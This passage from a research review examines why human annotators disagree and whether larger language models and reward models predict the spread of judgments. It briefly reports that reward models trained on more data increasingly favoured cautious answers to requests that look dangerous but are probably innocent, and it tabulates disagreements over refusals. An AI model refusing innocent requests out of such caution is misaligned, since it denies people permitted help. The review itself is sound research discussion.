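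Many researchers think that much human disagreement has similarly mundane causes, such as vague guidelines, careless or tired annotators, and posts stripped of their context. There is good evidence that instructions affect agreement. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021) describes an experiment in which one group of annotators said whether they personally found posts hateful, a second group judged whether the posts met criteria in detailed guidelines, and a control group received little instruction. The experiment measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

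| Instructions | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Personal judgment | 0.20 |
| Detailed guidelines | 0.78 |
| Little instruction | 0.15 |

Guidelines removed most of the disagreement. The control group also tended to disagree about the same posts as the group giving personal judgments, which suggests that people rely on their own views when instructions are minimal. A dataset creator who wants to enforce a particular rule can therefore reduce much of the disagreement by explaining the rule properly. A brief explanation may not be enough, since Gordon and colleagues cite a study in which giving annotators a definition of hate speech did little to improve agreement.

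But the annotators who followed the guidelines hadn't changed their minds about what is hateful. They were applying someone else's standard, so their agreement shows that the standard is clear, not that people accept it. The people who write the guidelines now have to settle the disagreement, and the labels no longer record it.

High agreement can make labels less useful. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, retell the story of researchers who wrote such precise rules for classifying television violence that *America's Funniest Home Videos* ended up in the same category as *Walker, Texas Ranger*, an action series. To reduce error without telling annotators what to answer, they recommend training annotators, keeping tasks short, and running a small pilot to find out why people disagree. They would try to eliminate disagreement about observable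 things, such as how often a name appears in a document, but preserve it where people have to draw on their own experiences and beliefs, as in identifying sexist language.

Statistical methods can help with data that researchers have already collected. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) used annotators' backgrounds to filter out unreliable labels while keeping disagreements between groups. It worked better than traditional aggregation on synthetic data, where the researchers knew the right answers. In real data, annotators who disagree with their own group could look unreliable.

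### Asking for reasons

Another way to find mistakes is to ask annotators to explain their labels and then let them reconsider. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) did this with 500 pairs of sentences from a collection in which earlier annotators had disagreed. Four annotators decided whether the first sentence made the second true, false or neither. They could choose more than one label, and wrote a one-sentence reason for each. At least a month later, they saw everyone's labels and reasons, including their own, without names, and judged whether each reason made sense.

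According to one text, a newspaper might charge as little as 5 or 6 cents each for preprinted inserts. Annotators judged whether it followed that inserts can cost as much as $5. One answered "true", another "false", and two "neither", because the text doesn't give a maximum. On reflection, the annotators who had answered "true" and "false" rejected their own reasons.

Weber-Genzel and colleagues counted a label as an error if the annotators who chose it later rejected all the reasons they had given for it. By this test, 15% of the distinct labels were errors. Removing these errors lowered the average number of different labels per pair from 1.76 to 1.50. If one label per pair is the minimum, this eliminated about a third of the variation. Agreement rose from 0.35 to 0.50, where 1 is perfect.

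When the researchers kept only labels whose reasons convinced most of the other annotators, agreement rose to 0.69 and the number of labels fell to 1.28. However, this partly replaces disagreement with a majority vote on the reasons, and an annotator whose argument persuades nobody else hasn't necessarily made a mistake.

*Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023) also collected annotators' reasons for their judgments about sentence pairs. Annotators could choose several labels but chose only one 83% of the time, so most of the variation came from people who each settled on one answer but disagreed with each other. Both studies used questions about what sentences imply. Reconsideration may remove less disagreement about toxicity, where people can understand each other's reasons and still weigh them differently.

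Open discussion would let annotators correct each other's factual errors, but it can also hide disagreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on jury theorems suggests that deliberation usually improves judgments, but warns that groups sometimes share misleading evidence or follow a bad leader. If four dissenters become one after a discussion, the other three may have learned something or may have given in. Asking them privately a few weeks later would help show which happened.

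### Difficult texts and hidden truths

Some texts are hard to interpret. *Mining the uncertainty patterns of humans and models* (Falk and Lapesa, 2025) studied tweets, Reddit posts and arguments that annotators had labelled for the moral concerns or values they expressed, such as care, fairness or politeness. It tested how well features of the text, including its complexity, emotional tone and irony, predicted disagreement. These features explained 18% of the variation in disagreement for tweets, 10% for Reddit posts and 3% for arguments, and complexity contributed most in all three.

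The remaining disagreement isn't necessarily due to different values. Falk and Lapesa had no information about the annotators, and with only three or four labels for a typical tweet, the measured disagreement depends heavily on chance. Annotators were also labeling the values a text expresses, not their own. Two people with identical values could easily disagree about whether an angry tweet about a politician appeals to fairness or to loyalty.

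Researchers sometimes assume an answer to this question. *Beyond Human Judgment* (Skorski and Landowska, 2025) compared three language models with nearly 700 annotators who had marked moral content in more than 100,000 texts. Its statistical model assumes that each text has a hidden true label and that each annotator has their own error rates. It estimates the labels and error rates together, giving more weight to annotators who seem reliable.

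Suppose ten equally reliable annotators are each right 80% of the time, and "toxic" and "not toxic" are equally likely in advance. Each vote multiplies the odds in favour of its label by 0.8/0.2, or 4. If the annotators vote 6 to 4 for "toxic", four votes on each side cancel, and the remaining two give odds of 16 to 1, or a 94% probability that the comment is "really" toxic. If 100 such annotators split 60 to 40, the odds exceed a trillion to one, so under this model the 40 dissenters are almost certainly wrong.

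On this assumption, the language models typically ranked among the best 25% of annotators. They missed 19.4% of the moral content, compared with 52.7% for people, but had more false alarms (16.1% against 10.1%). Skorski and Landowska conclude that people overlook moral content. An expert checked some of the texts where the models had found much more moral content than people had, and mostly agreed with the models' labels. But an annotator who thinks that only explicit moral language should count would also appear to miss a lot. The comparison is fair if there is a right answer about what counts; otherwise it measures how closely annotators match the standard that the statistical model inferred.

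Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*, compared three language models with individual annotators on toxicity, offensiveness and politeness. Disagreement among the annotators predicted whether a model would agree with any one of them far better than the annotator's gender, race or education did. Brown and colleagues attribute this partly to difficulty, but they measured disagreement, which they acknowledge can also reflect legitimate differences of opinion. The result also follows largely from arithmetic, because a model can agree with all ten annotators when they are unanimous but with at most six when they split 6 to 4, whatever the reason for the split.

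### Would ideal judges agree?

Some philosophers hold that people who knew all the relevant facts and reasoned carefully and impartially would converge on the same moral judgments. If they are right, moral questions have correct answers, and even when people disagree sincerely and stably, someone is mistaken. Annotators don't work under anything close to these ideal conditions. In the chatbot safety study, raters spent a median of two minutes on each conversation. More information and time would presumably remove some of their disagreement.

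The usual reply is that people can agree on every fact and still weigh, say, free expression and protection from insult differently, and that no further evidence would show that one of them has the weights wrong. A defender of convergence can answer that better reasoning might change the weights too, but nobody can test this because there is no panel of ideal judges to consult.

Even if ideal judges would agree, today's majority may not be close to their answer. Condorcet's theorem requires each voter to do better than chance, and when they do worse, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong. If each annotator had only a 40% chance of giving the answer that ideal judges would reach, the majority of a panel of three would be wrong 65% of the time, and the majority of a panel of 101 about 98% of the time.

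## Do larger models predict the spread of human judgments better?

Researchers can test whether a model predicts a 6-to-4 vote, whatever the reason for the split. Two large studies have done this with models of many sizes, and larger models did better on average in both. But one study found that size helped least on the items that divided people most, and the other found that post-training made models worse on such items. The newest models in either study date from the first half of 2025, though a few smaller studies from 2026 cover more recent ones.

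### Five sizes of model, five datasets

Ni and colleagues tested models with 8, 14, 32, 70 and 671 billion parameters on five datasets. One contains posts from the social network Gab, labelled for hate speech. Three contain Reddit comments labelled for positive, negative or ambiguous emotions. The fifth contains pairs of chatbot answers compared for helpfulness. The researchers drew 1,000 random items and another 200 contested ones from each dataset. The prompts included the annotators' guidelines and a reminder that people might disagree. In the main tests, the models estimated what share of annotators would say yes.

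They measure disagreement in two ways. Variance correlation shows whether a model can identify the items that divide people. Distributional alignment is the average gap between the predicted and actual shares, so a lower score is better despite the name.

A smaller gap doesn't always mean a model is better at identifying divisive items. Suppose 33% of annotators say yes to one item and 40% to another. A model that predicts 40% and 33% has an average gap of 0.07 but picks the wrong item as the more divisive. One that predicts 15% and 40% has a larger average gap, 0.09, but picks the right one.

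Ni and colleagues measured the effect of size in 30 settings by correlating performance with the logarithm of the number of parameters. The settings were all the combinations of the five datasets, three ways of reasoning, and prompts with or without five worked examples.

| What the model had to predict | Settings in which larger models did better |
|---|---|
| Majority label (F1), random items | 86.7% |
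| Variance correlation, random items | 73.3% |
| Distributional alignment, random items | 70.0% |
| Distributional alignment, contested items | 56.7% |

The last figure is 17 out of 30 settings. Each correlation comes from only five models, so it would have to be at least about 0.88 to be statistically significant by itself. None of the 30 correlations for contested items is significant. A test that pools the settings finds a significant effect (p < 0.05), but the settings aren't independent because they share models and items.

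The effect also varied between datasets. Larger models were better at identifying the divisive items among chatbot answers in all six settings, but with negative emotions they did worse on both measures in all six settings for random items. Ni and colleagues couldn't explain the difference. It may be partly because the five sizes come from different developers. The conventional models were a Llama-based model at 8 billion parameters, Qwen models at 14 and 32 billion, another Llama at 70 billion and DeepSeek-V3 at 671 billion. Any differences in how these companies train their models therefore look like effects of size.

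### Reasoning and contested items

Ni and colleagues also compared conventional models, trained with human feedback, with the DeepSeek-R1 family, whose long reasoning comes from training on verifiable rewards. On contested items, the R1 models beat their counterparts in 18% of 50 comparisons. On random items, they beat them in 62% of comparisons on distributional alignment and 40% on variance correlation, though the second result wasn't statistically significant.

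Reasoning itself didn't seem to be the problem. Conventional models did better with step-by-step reasoning in 64% to 72% of comparisons, depending on the measure. Making the R1 models reason longer, by replacing the marker that ends their reasoning with the word "Wait", rarely made a significant difference.

The average gaps on contested items, taken over all five datasets and model sizes, show where the R1 models fell behind:

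| Method | Without worked examples | With five worked examples |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional model, direct answer | 0.260 | 0.243 |
| Conventional model, step-by-step reasoning | 0.211 | 0.238 |
| R1 family | 0.246 | 0.264 |

The R1 models did worse than conventional models that reasoned. Without worked examples, though, they did slightly better than conventional models that answered directly.

All six gaps are large. On a contested item, the minority makes up between a third and a half of the annotators, so a model that always answered "50%" would have an average gap of at most 0.167, which is smaller than any gap in the table. The test therefore mostly rewards answers near 50%. It is also somewhat unfair, because the models aren't told that the researchers picked these items for their close votes. Suppose that posts of a certain kind typically get 20% "hateful" votes, and a few get 40%.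 Only those few enter the contested set, so a model that correctly predicts 20% for posts of this kind will look overconfident. The 18% figure is good evidence that the R1 models gave firmer predictions than their counterparts, but weaker evidence that they were worse at identifying what divides people.

Ni and colleagues suggest that training on problems with one right answer teaches models to look for one right answer everywhere. They read 40 cases in which R1 and DeepSeek-V3 gave very different predictions. In 85% of them, R1's reasoning focused on the annotation guidelines and treated all annotators as applying them the same way, while V3's considered how people from different backgrounds might react. When a post contained no slurs or profanity, such as one gloating about the left's distress over a Supreme Court justice's retirement, R1 typically predicted that nobody would call it hateful.

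This is a plausible explanation, but 40 cases from a single pair of models can't establish it, especially since the researchers picked cases where the two differed most. A model's written reasoning also doesn't always reflect what produced its answer. DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to train only the largest R1 model. It made the smaller ones by fine-tuning Llama and Qwen models on R1's output, so most of the 50 comparisons test the imitation of R1's reasoning rather than reinforcement learning.

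If rewarding a single right answer causes the problem, rewarding a different answer should help. *Reasoning Boosts Opinion Alignment in LLMs* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models to reason about policy questions, rewarding them for matching the stance that a particular survey respondent or political party had taken. It reports that reasoning needs large datasets to be effective. This method predicts one person or party at a time, so a developer would still have to combine many predictions to get the spread of judgments.

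### Small models with labels

Ni and colleagues also fine-tuned two small models, ModernBERT and DeBERTa, to predict the share of annotators directly, using 1,250 to 2,000 items from each dataset. On the disagreement measures, the better of the two beat the best prompted model in eight of ten tests (random and contested items in each of five datasets). The exceptions were random chatbot answers and contested hate speech, where prompted models did better. On random hate speech posts, for example, DeBERTa had a variance correlation of 0.55, compared with 0.46 for the best prompted model.

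One of the eight wins is misleading. ModernBERT had an average gap of only 0.094 on contested chatbot answers, but its variance correlation on random ones was 0.003, so it had not learned which pairs of answers divide people. It probably gave middling predictions for everything, which works well on contested items and badly elsewhere.

The small models' other wins show how much fine-tuning on labels helps, and are consistent with the results on soft-label training. They don't show that small models are better than large ones, because Ni and colleagues didn't fine-tune the large models on the same labels.

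### SimBench

The second study, *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025), is broader and less focused on annotation. It combines 20 existing datasets, with participants from more than 130 countries, and tests 45 models with up to 405 billion parameters. The datasets include opinion surveys, Moral Machine dilemmas, safety ratings of chatbot conversations, personality questionnaires and ratings of jokes. For each question, the model had to predict what share of a group of people chose each answer.

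The score uses total variation distance (TVD), which is half the sum of the gaps between predicted and actual shares. On a yes-or-no question, this is just the gap between the predicted and actual shares of "yes" answers. P stands for the human distribution, Q for the model's prediction and U for an even split among the options:

S = 100 × (1 − TVD(P,Q)/TVD(P,U))

A perfect prediction scores 100 and a 50/50 guess scores 0. If 90% of people say yes and the model predicts 80%, the model is off by 0.1 and a 50/50 guess is off by 0.4, so the score is 100 × (1 − 0.1/0.4) = 75. When people split evenly, a 50/50 guess has no error and the formula would divide by zero, so Hu and colleagues replaced the denominator with its average over the whole dataset. As a result, a 50/50 guess no longer scores 0 on every question. If that average is 0.3, the guess scores 67 where people split 60/40 and −33 where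 they split 90/10.

The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 followed with about 34.5, and ten models scored below zero. Models did best on opinion surveys and worse on moral dilemmas and risky choices. On questionnaires about manipulativeness and conspiracy theories, even leading models often did worse than a prediction that split people evenly among the answers. Developers train assistants not to express such attitudes, which may make it harder for the models to predict how many people hold them.

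Each tenfold increase in parameters raised scores by roughly the same number of points. The instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 models scored −0.2 with 8 billion parameters, 16.6 with 70 billion and 28.4 with 405 billion, or about 17 points per tenfold increase. At that rate, a model would need to be nearly 20,000 times as large as the largest of these to get a perfect score. But the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 model with 27 billion parameters did no better than the one with 12 billion, and the base version of Llama 3.1 did slightly worse with 70 billion parameters (1.2) than with 8 billion (4.1).

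The Qwen2.5 family shows how much the gain from size depends on post-training:

| Parameters (billions) | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8.8 | −12.0 |
| 7 | 8.8 | 6.4 |
| 14 | 11.9 | 20.8 |
| 32 | 12.3 | 23.8 |
| 72 | 13.3 | 27.6 |

Extra computation while answering made little difference. More reasoning effort raised the score of OpenAI's o4-mini from 27.8 to 29.0, but a reasoning budget lowered Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 40.8 to 39.5. Step-by-step prompting lowered GPT-4.1's score by 1.4 points and raised DeepSeek-V3's by 0.3. Hu and colleagues suspect that careful deliberation is a poor model of people who answer quickly and by rule of thumb. Broad knowledge seems to matter more. Across eight models, SimBench scores correlated at 0.94 with scores on a test of knowledge and reasoning in many subjects, but only at 0.48 with scores on a competition mathematics test.

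### Instruction tuning helps where people agree

Hu and colleagues compared 13 base models with their instruction-tuned versions and sorted the questions by how evenly people's answers were split, measured as entropy rescaled to a maximum of 1. On the questions with the most agreement, instruction tuning raised scores by up to 40 points. The benefit shrank steadily as entropy rose (r = −0.94) and disappeared at around 0.8. Above that, the instruction-tuned models did worse than the base models.

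On a yes-or-no question, an entropy of 0.8 corresponds to a split of about 76/24. A 60/40 split has an entropy of 0.97, so it is well inside the range where instruction tuning does harm. The correlation is so strong partly because it is between averages over many questions, and individual questions vary far more.

Hu and colleagues explain the pattern with the two directions of KL divergence. Pre-training minimises KL(P‖Q), where P is now the distribution of the training text. This direction is "mass-covering" because the loss becomes very large if the model gives almost no probability to something that people often write, so the model has to spread its probability over everything people write. Reinforcement learning from human feedback in effect minimises KL(Q‖T), where T is a target distribution that favours high-reward answers. This direction is "mode-seeking" because the penalty for ignoring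 one answer is limited if the model concentrates on another that the target favours. Suppose the target is 60/40 and the model puts all its probability on the more popular answer. The divergence is infinite in the first direction and −ln 0.6, or 0.511, in the second.

However, both divergences are zero if the model outputs exactly 60/40, and on a multiple-choice question nothing prevents it from doing so. The shape of the target probably matters more than the direction. When developers penalise a model for moving away from its starting point, as they usually do in this kind of training, the target is

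T(y) ∝ B(y) × e^(r(y)/β)

B(y) is the starting model's probability for answer y, r(y) is the answer's reward, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the starting model gives two answers 60% and 40%, the first earns one more unit of reward, and β is 0.5. The odds in favour of the first answer rise from 1.5 to 1.5 × e², or about 11, a probability of 92%. Training reduces the minority's share because the reward favours the majority's answer, and this happens even in a model that matches its target perfectly.

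OLMo 2's developers released a version of each model after every stage of post-training, and the scores of these versions fit the mode-seeking account poorly. The 13-billion-parameter model scored 13.8 as a base model, −20.5 after supervised fine-tuning, 9.4 after training on preference comparisons, and 9.6 after a final stage with verifiable rewards. Supervised fine-tuning uses the mass-covering loss, yet it lowered the score at all three sizes Hu and colleagues tested. Preference training then raised it at two of the three. But these are overall scores, so they don't show what happened on divided questions.

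Part of the pattern may have a simpler cause. A base model that gives fairly even answers to everything will be close to the true spread whenever people are divided, even if it cannot predict which questions divide them. In *Speak vs. Know* (2026), for example, one model stated a spread of opinions without being told which country to describe. Among 66 countries and regions in the World Values Survey, Mongolia was the second closest match, because Mongolians' answers were almost evenly spread.

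Instruction tuning still helped overall, with a net gain of 4.72 points. Hu and colleagues used a mediation analysis to separate the part of this effect that passes through the entropy of the model's predictions from the part that doesn't. Instruction tuning lowered entropy by 0.11 on average, and each unit of entropy added 15.6 points, so the loss of entropy lowered accuracy by about 1.74 points. The remaining effect was a gain of 6.46 points, which Hu and colleagues attribute to following instructions better. This split depends on assumptions, including that nothing else affects both the entropy of a prediction and its accuracy. The 6.46 points also include the effect of a change in method, because the researchers read base models' predictions from their token probabilities but asked instruction-tuned models to write percentages.

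### Stating a split and acting it out

That difference in method matters because a model can describe a divided public accurately and still give nearly the same answer each time it is asked. In 98.3% of comparisons on contested items, Ni and colleagues found a smaller gap when they asked for a percentage than when they sampled ten answers and counted them. Sampling was usually better for predicting the majority label.

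*Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tested base and post-trained models on the same two tasks, using 59 Pew Research Center questions about economics. In the first task, the model estimated what share of Americans, or of a particular group, would choose each answer. In the second, it played one survey participant after another in a simulated interview, and a second model sorted its replies into the survey's categories. The table shows the average TVD from the real answers. Predicting an even split across the answers would give a TVD of 0.271.

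| Model | Stating, base | Stating, post-trained | Acting out, base | Acting out, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, 7 billion parameters | 0.278 | 0.285 | 0.248 | 0.372 |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 0.236 | 0.213 | 0.263 | 0.458 |
| Olmo 3, 32 billion | 0.223 | 0.185 | 0.274 | 0.427 |

Post-training made the two larger models better at stating the split, but made all three much worse at acting it out. The larger Olmo model was better than the smaller one at stating the split but slightly worse at acting it out, both before and after post-training. Two sizes from one family are too few to establish a trend, but the results suggest that the gains from size in SimBench may apply to what models can report about public opinion and not to how varied their own answers are.

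*Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026) reports that giving models personas and sampling more randomly added some variety to their answers but didn't reproduce the human spread. Training on human choices works better when researchers sample a model's answers than when they ask it to state the distribution. In *BehaviorBench* (2026), Centaur, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned on people's decisions in psychology experiments, ranked second with the first method and last with the other.

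A platform that wants to know how many readers would object to a post only needs the model to state a percentage. Someone using a model in place of a panel of annotators needs the model's answers themselves to vary, and post-training harms this second use the most.

### Imitating particular groups

Hu and colleagues also asked models to predict the answers of specific groups, such as women or people aged 30 to 49. They compared each score with the model's score on the same question for the general population. All five of the models they tested did worse with groups, by 1.3 to 4.6 points on average. The losses varied with the trait that defined the group:

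| Trait | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Religious practice | −9.9 |
| Political affiliation or ideology | −5.0 |
| Religious affiliation | −4.8 |
| Income or social standing | −4.5 |
| Education | −2.6 |
| Age | −1.5 |
| Gender | −1.2 |

These are probably close to the worst case, because Hu and colleagues chose questions on which groups differed a lot. Reasoning may increase the loss. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost 3.1 points without a reasoning budget and 4.6 with one, while DeepSeek-R1 lost 3.8 points and DeepSeek-V3 lost 1.3.

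Grief-Albert and colleagues found that when post-trained models acted out six groups, including Democrats, Republicans and Protestants, the differences between the groups were about twice as large as in the real survey. Base models shrank the differences to about 70% of their real size but were better at reproducing which groups resemble each other. A post-trained model playing a Republican may therefore exaggerate how Republicans differ from other groups.

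These findings weaken the reply that a large model can serve everyone by answering each group differently. That approach requires predicting how each group's views differ from the average, and models' predictions are least accurate for groups defined by religion and politics, which often matter in disputes about values.

### Varying only the scale

The two large studies' results on reasoning training may differ because of the questions they scored. DeepSeek-R1 scored slightly higher than DeepSeek-V3 on SimBench (34.5 against 32.9), but SimBench's overall score averages over many questions on which most people agree. Ni and colleagues found that R1 did clearly worse only on contested items, with mixed results on random ones. SimBench doesn't report whether size helps less on divided questions, so the evidence for that comes from Ni and colleagues alone.

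Neither study isolated size from other differences between models. *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2026) came closer by testing 85 base models with the same architecture and source of training text. Only the number of parameters and the amount of text varied, within compute budgets from 10^18 to 10^20 operations. The models predicted how groups in 17 countries and territories had answered the World Values Survey, and the loss was the KL divergence of their predictions from the real answers. Among the best models for each budget, the loss fell steadily as compute grew, and compute accounted for 85% of its variation.

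This is the best evidence that scale itself improves the prediction of divided opinion. The models are tiny by current standards, and all are base models, so it doesn't show how much of the gain remains after post-training.

Ziems and colleagues then tested 35 larger base models, with up to 70 billion parameters, and found that general ability was much more closely related to accuracy for some populations than for others. Scores on general benchmarks accounted for 60% of the variation in how well models predicted Canadians' answers, but only 8% for Myanmar and 6% for Pakistan. The relationship was stronger for places whose cities appeared more often in a sample of training text.

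The paper estimates that 83 times as much computation could bring the divergence for Myanmar, now 0.48 at best, close to zero. That looks too optimistic, partly because it assumes that the loss falls in a straight line until it reaches zero. If the estimated slope is that of a power law, the form the paper gives for its scaling laws, the same increase would lower the divergence only to about 0.16. Some groups in the data also have as few as 30 respondents. On a question with four options, even a model that predicted the whole population's views exactly would have an average divergence of about 0.05 from a sample that small.

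Scale also did not help models predict some kinds of behaviour. Ziems and colleagues tested the same models on choices from psychology experiments. They expect that scale alone will not improve performance on at least a third of those tasks, including some that involve attitudes to risk.

### Models from 2026

Newer models seem better at stating how people's answers are distributed. Claude Opus 4.6 had an average total variation distance (TVD) of 0.142 on the Pew questions, compared with 0.185 for the best of the smaller models in the same study. Anthropic doesn't publish the model's size, so the improvement can't be attributed to scale.

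Models' sampled answers still miss much of the spread in human judgments. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) collected 40 answers from each of four models for 2,000 Reddit comments, with 28 possible labels, and measured their distance from annotators' labels on a scale from 0 to 1. The distance was 0.558 for GPT-5.4-mini, 0.587 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.453 for Qwen3-8B, but 0.299 for RoBERTa-base, a much smaller model fine-tuned on labels from the same dataset. The distance grew as annotators disagreed more, for RoBERTa as well as the others. Some of that growth is noise in the human labels, because each comment had only three to five annotators. The paper concludes that closing the gap takes fine-tuning rather than scale, but it didn't compare different sizes of the same model.

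Some models err in the other direction. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) found that models were less certain about questions on which three human annotators agreed less, as they should be. But for most models, the most common mismatch was answering "unknown" or "hard to say" when an annotator had taken a side.

The only comparison of successive frontier models, in *Posterior Twins* (2026), used just 226 examples. The paper also presents its own simulation models. "Accuracy" here means predicting the most common answer, and a lower distance means a better match to the full spread of human answers.

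| Model | Accuracy | Distance from the human spread |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74.9% | 2.59 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.2% | 3.99 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.1% | 4.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 77.0% | 2.87 |

The accuracy differences are too small to mean much with so few examples. GPT-5.5 was further from the human spread than its predecessor, while Claude Opus 4.7 was closer than its own predecessor. Outsiders can't tell how much of either change came from post-training, because developers of frontier models don't release their base versions.

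## Does more preference data make a better reward model?

Reward models, which guide much of post-training, learn from people's choices between pairs of answers. If scale helps on tasks where people disagree, a larger reward model trained on more comparisons should predict those choices better.

Most reward models use a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. The model gives each answer a score, r, and the difference between two scores determines the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B:

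P(A preferred) = 1/(1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a difference of 0.41 gives 60%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. The loss is again log loss, applied to the probability of the answer the person chose.

### Fifteen million votes

*WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested how reward models scale when trained on votes from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. For each question, the team, mostly from Alibaba's Qwen group, took two replies with different net votes (upvotes minus downvotes) and treated the one with more as preferred. They trained models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on about 15 million of these pairs and tracked the models' loss on 12 test sets as the training data grew.

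| Kind of test | What the model had to prefer | Effect of more training data |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed answers (3 test sets) | A sound answer over one with a planted error or one that misses the question | Loss fell as a power law at every size |
| Known answers (6) | The correct answer in mathematics, coding, science and similar tasks | Loss fell throughout for the 72-billion model, on only some tests for the 7-billion model, and on none for the 1.5-billion model |
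| Subjective preference (3) | The answer that a particular group of judges chose | No downward trend at any size |

The judges in the subjective tests were visitors to Chatbot Arena (a website where people compare two chatbots' answers), trained annotators who rated answers for the HelpSteer2 dataset, and GPT-4. On these tests, the smallest model did noticeably worse than the 7-billion and 72-billion-parameter models, which were about equal.

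### Length and formatting

Wang and colleagues think style explains much of this. Their models relied too heavily on length at first. Early in training, a model picked the preferred reply 82% of the time when that reply was longer, but only 57% of the time when it was shorter. More training raised the second figure without lowering the first. Larger models also relied less on length and formatting. If a test's judges reward long answers full of headings and lists, a model that has stopped favoring such answers will score worse, even if it has improved at everything else.

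To check this, the team added style back into each model's predictions. They replaced the difference in scores with

R = α(r_A − r_B) + β₁Z₁ + β₂Z₂ + β₃Z₃ + β₄Z₄

The Zs measure how much the two answers differ in length, lists, headings and bold text. For length, Wang and colleagues divided the difference by the sum, so answers of 300 and 100 tokens give 0.5 before rescaling. They fitted α and the βs to the test's own labels. If the judges liked long answers, β₁ was positive and compensated for the model's scores not depending on length.

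With this correction for style, the 72-billion-parameter model beat the 7-billion one on the Chatbot Arena votes and the trained annotators' ratings, though it remained slightly behind on GPT-4's choices. Size therefore helped on most of the subjective tests, but more training data still brought no gain.

Style can't be the whole explanation, because loss also didn't fall on the trained annotators' ratings, where the style correction hardly changed the results. Wang and colleagues suspect that the forum votes conflict with the judges' preferences in other ways too, but they measured only length and formatting.

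Some of the labels are also wrong. One Chatbot Arena user asked whether a statement about divisibility was true and preferred a false proof to a correct counterexample. A model trained on Stack Exchange scored the proof at −1.84 and the counterexample at 0.76, giving the user's choice a probability of 7%. Its loss on this pair was 2.67 nats, compared with 0.69 for guessing at random. A model that gets better at mathematics has a higher loss on pairs like this one. Wang and colleagues show only a few examples, so it isn't clear how common such errors are.

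### Whose votes?

The models had not reached the floor set by disagreement among the judges, which rules out another possible explanation. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 800,000 Stack Exchange pairs predicted 62.8% of Chatbot Arena votes, and further training on other preference datasets raised the 72-billion-parameter model well above that. The table shows how often the larger model predicted the Arena votes after training on each dataset, with and without earlier training on the forum votes. These figures are not corrected for style.

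| Dataset for further training | Pairs | Without forum votes | With forum votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 7,000 | 62.2% | 65.5% |
| UltraFeedback | 100,000 | 62.1% | 64.5% |
| RLHFlow | 800,000 | 67.6% | 68.3% |

The forum votes helped most when the other dataset was small. UltraFeedback has 14 times as many pairs as HelpSteer2 but worked no better, so the number of pairs isn't all that matters. The plateau in the main experiment therefore shows that more votes from Stack Exchange stopped helping to predict other people's choices, not that more data of any kind would be useless.

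Most of Stack Exchange's content is about programming and mathematics, and its users are not representative of the world's population. Wang and colleagues argue that preferences carry over between topics, because a model trained only on the mathematics site predicted Chatbot Arena votes as well as one trained on the whole network. But accuracy depended on the forum. With the same number of pairs, training on Quora votes gave an accuracy of 60.2% and training on Reddit votes gave 55.1%. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the higher quality of Stack Exchange's data, but it could also be because the three communities like different things.

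They also tried removing the pairs on which an existing reward model disagreed with the vote. A model trained only on the removed pairs predicted 38% of Chatbot Arena votes, so it had learned roughly the opposite preferences. Wang and colleagues take this as a reason to treat contradictory votes as genuine preferences rather than noise. But random voting would produce the same result, because a model trained only on votes that contradict a reward model will learn the opposite preferences.

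The three subjective tests measure helpfulness and taste, so they provide little evidence about moral disagreement. A test of harmlessness comes closest to a dispute about values. Loss on that test fell with more data for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, levelled off for the 7-billion model and rose for the 72-billion model. Wang and colleagues attribute part of the rise to requests that look dangerous but are probably innocent, such as questions about weapons in a game. With more training, the models increasingly favoured the cautious answer, which the test scores as a mistake even though some people would consider it good judgment.

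Reward models scale more smoothly when all the preferences come from one source. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) trained models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and found that a single formula fitted the results well, even with noise in the labels. But a fixed 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied every preference, so the smaller models had one consistent source to learn from.

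### Why people prefer different answers

A forum pair records only which reply got more votes. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied two datasets that keep each annotator's choice. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of chatbot answers with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five. The paper called a pair "diverging" if annotators disagreed about which answer was better and at least one had more than a slight preference. In MultiPref, 39% of pairs were diverging, compared with 24% in HelpSteer2.

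The team then read samples of these pairs and sorted the disagreements by cause. A disagreement can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Level of technical difficulty | 10% | 10% |
| Ambiguous request | 20% | 22% |
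| Refusal on grounds of safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal on grounds of ability | 4% | 4% |
| One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Length is the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. For example, when someone asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, annotators disagreed about whether a 356-word answer was better than a 53-word one. The style correction in *WorldPM* uses one set of βs for all the judges in a test, so it can correct for an average preference for long answers, but not for differences between judges who want detail and those who want brevity.

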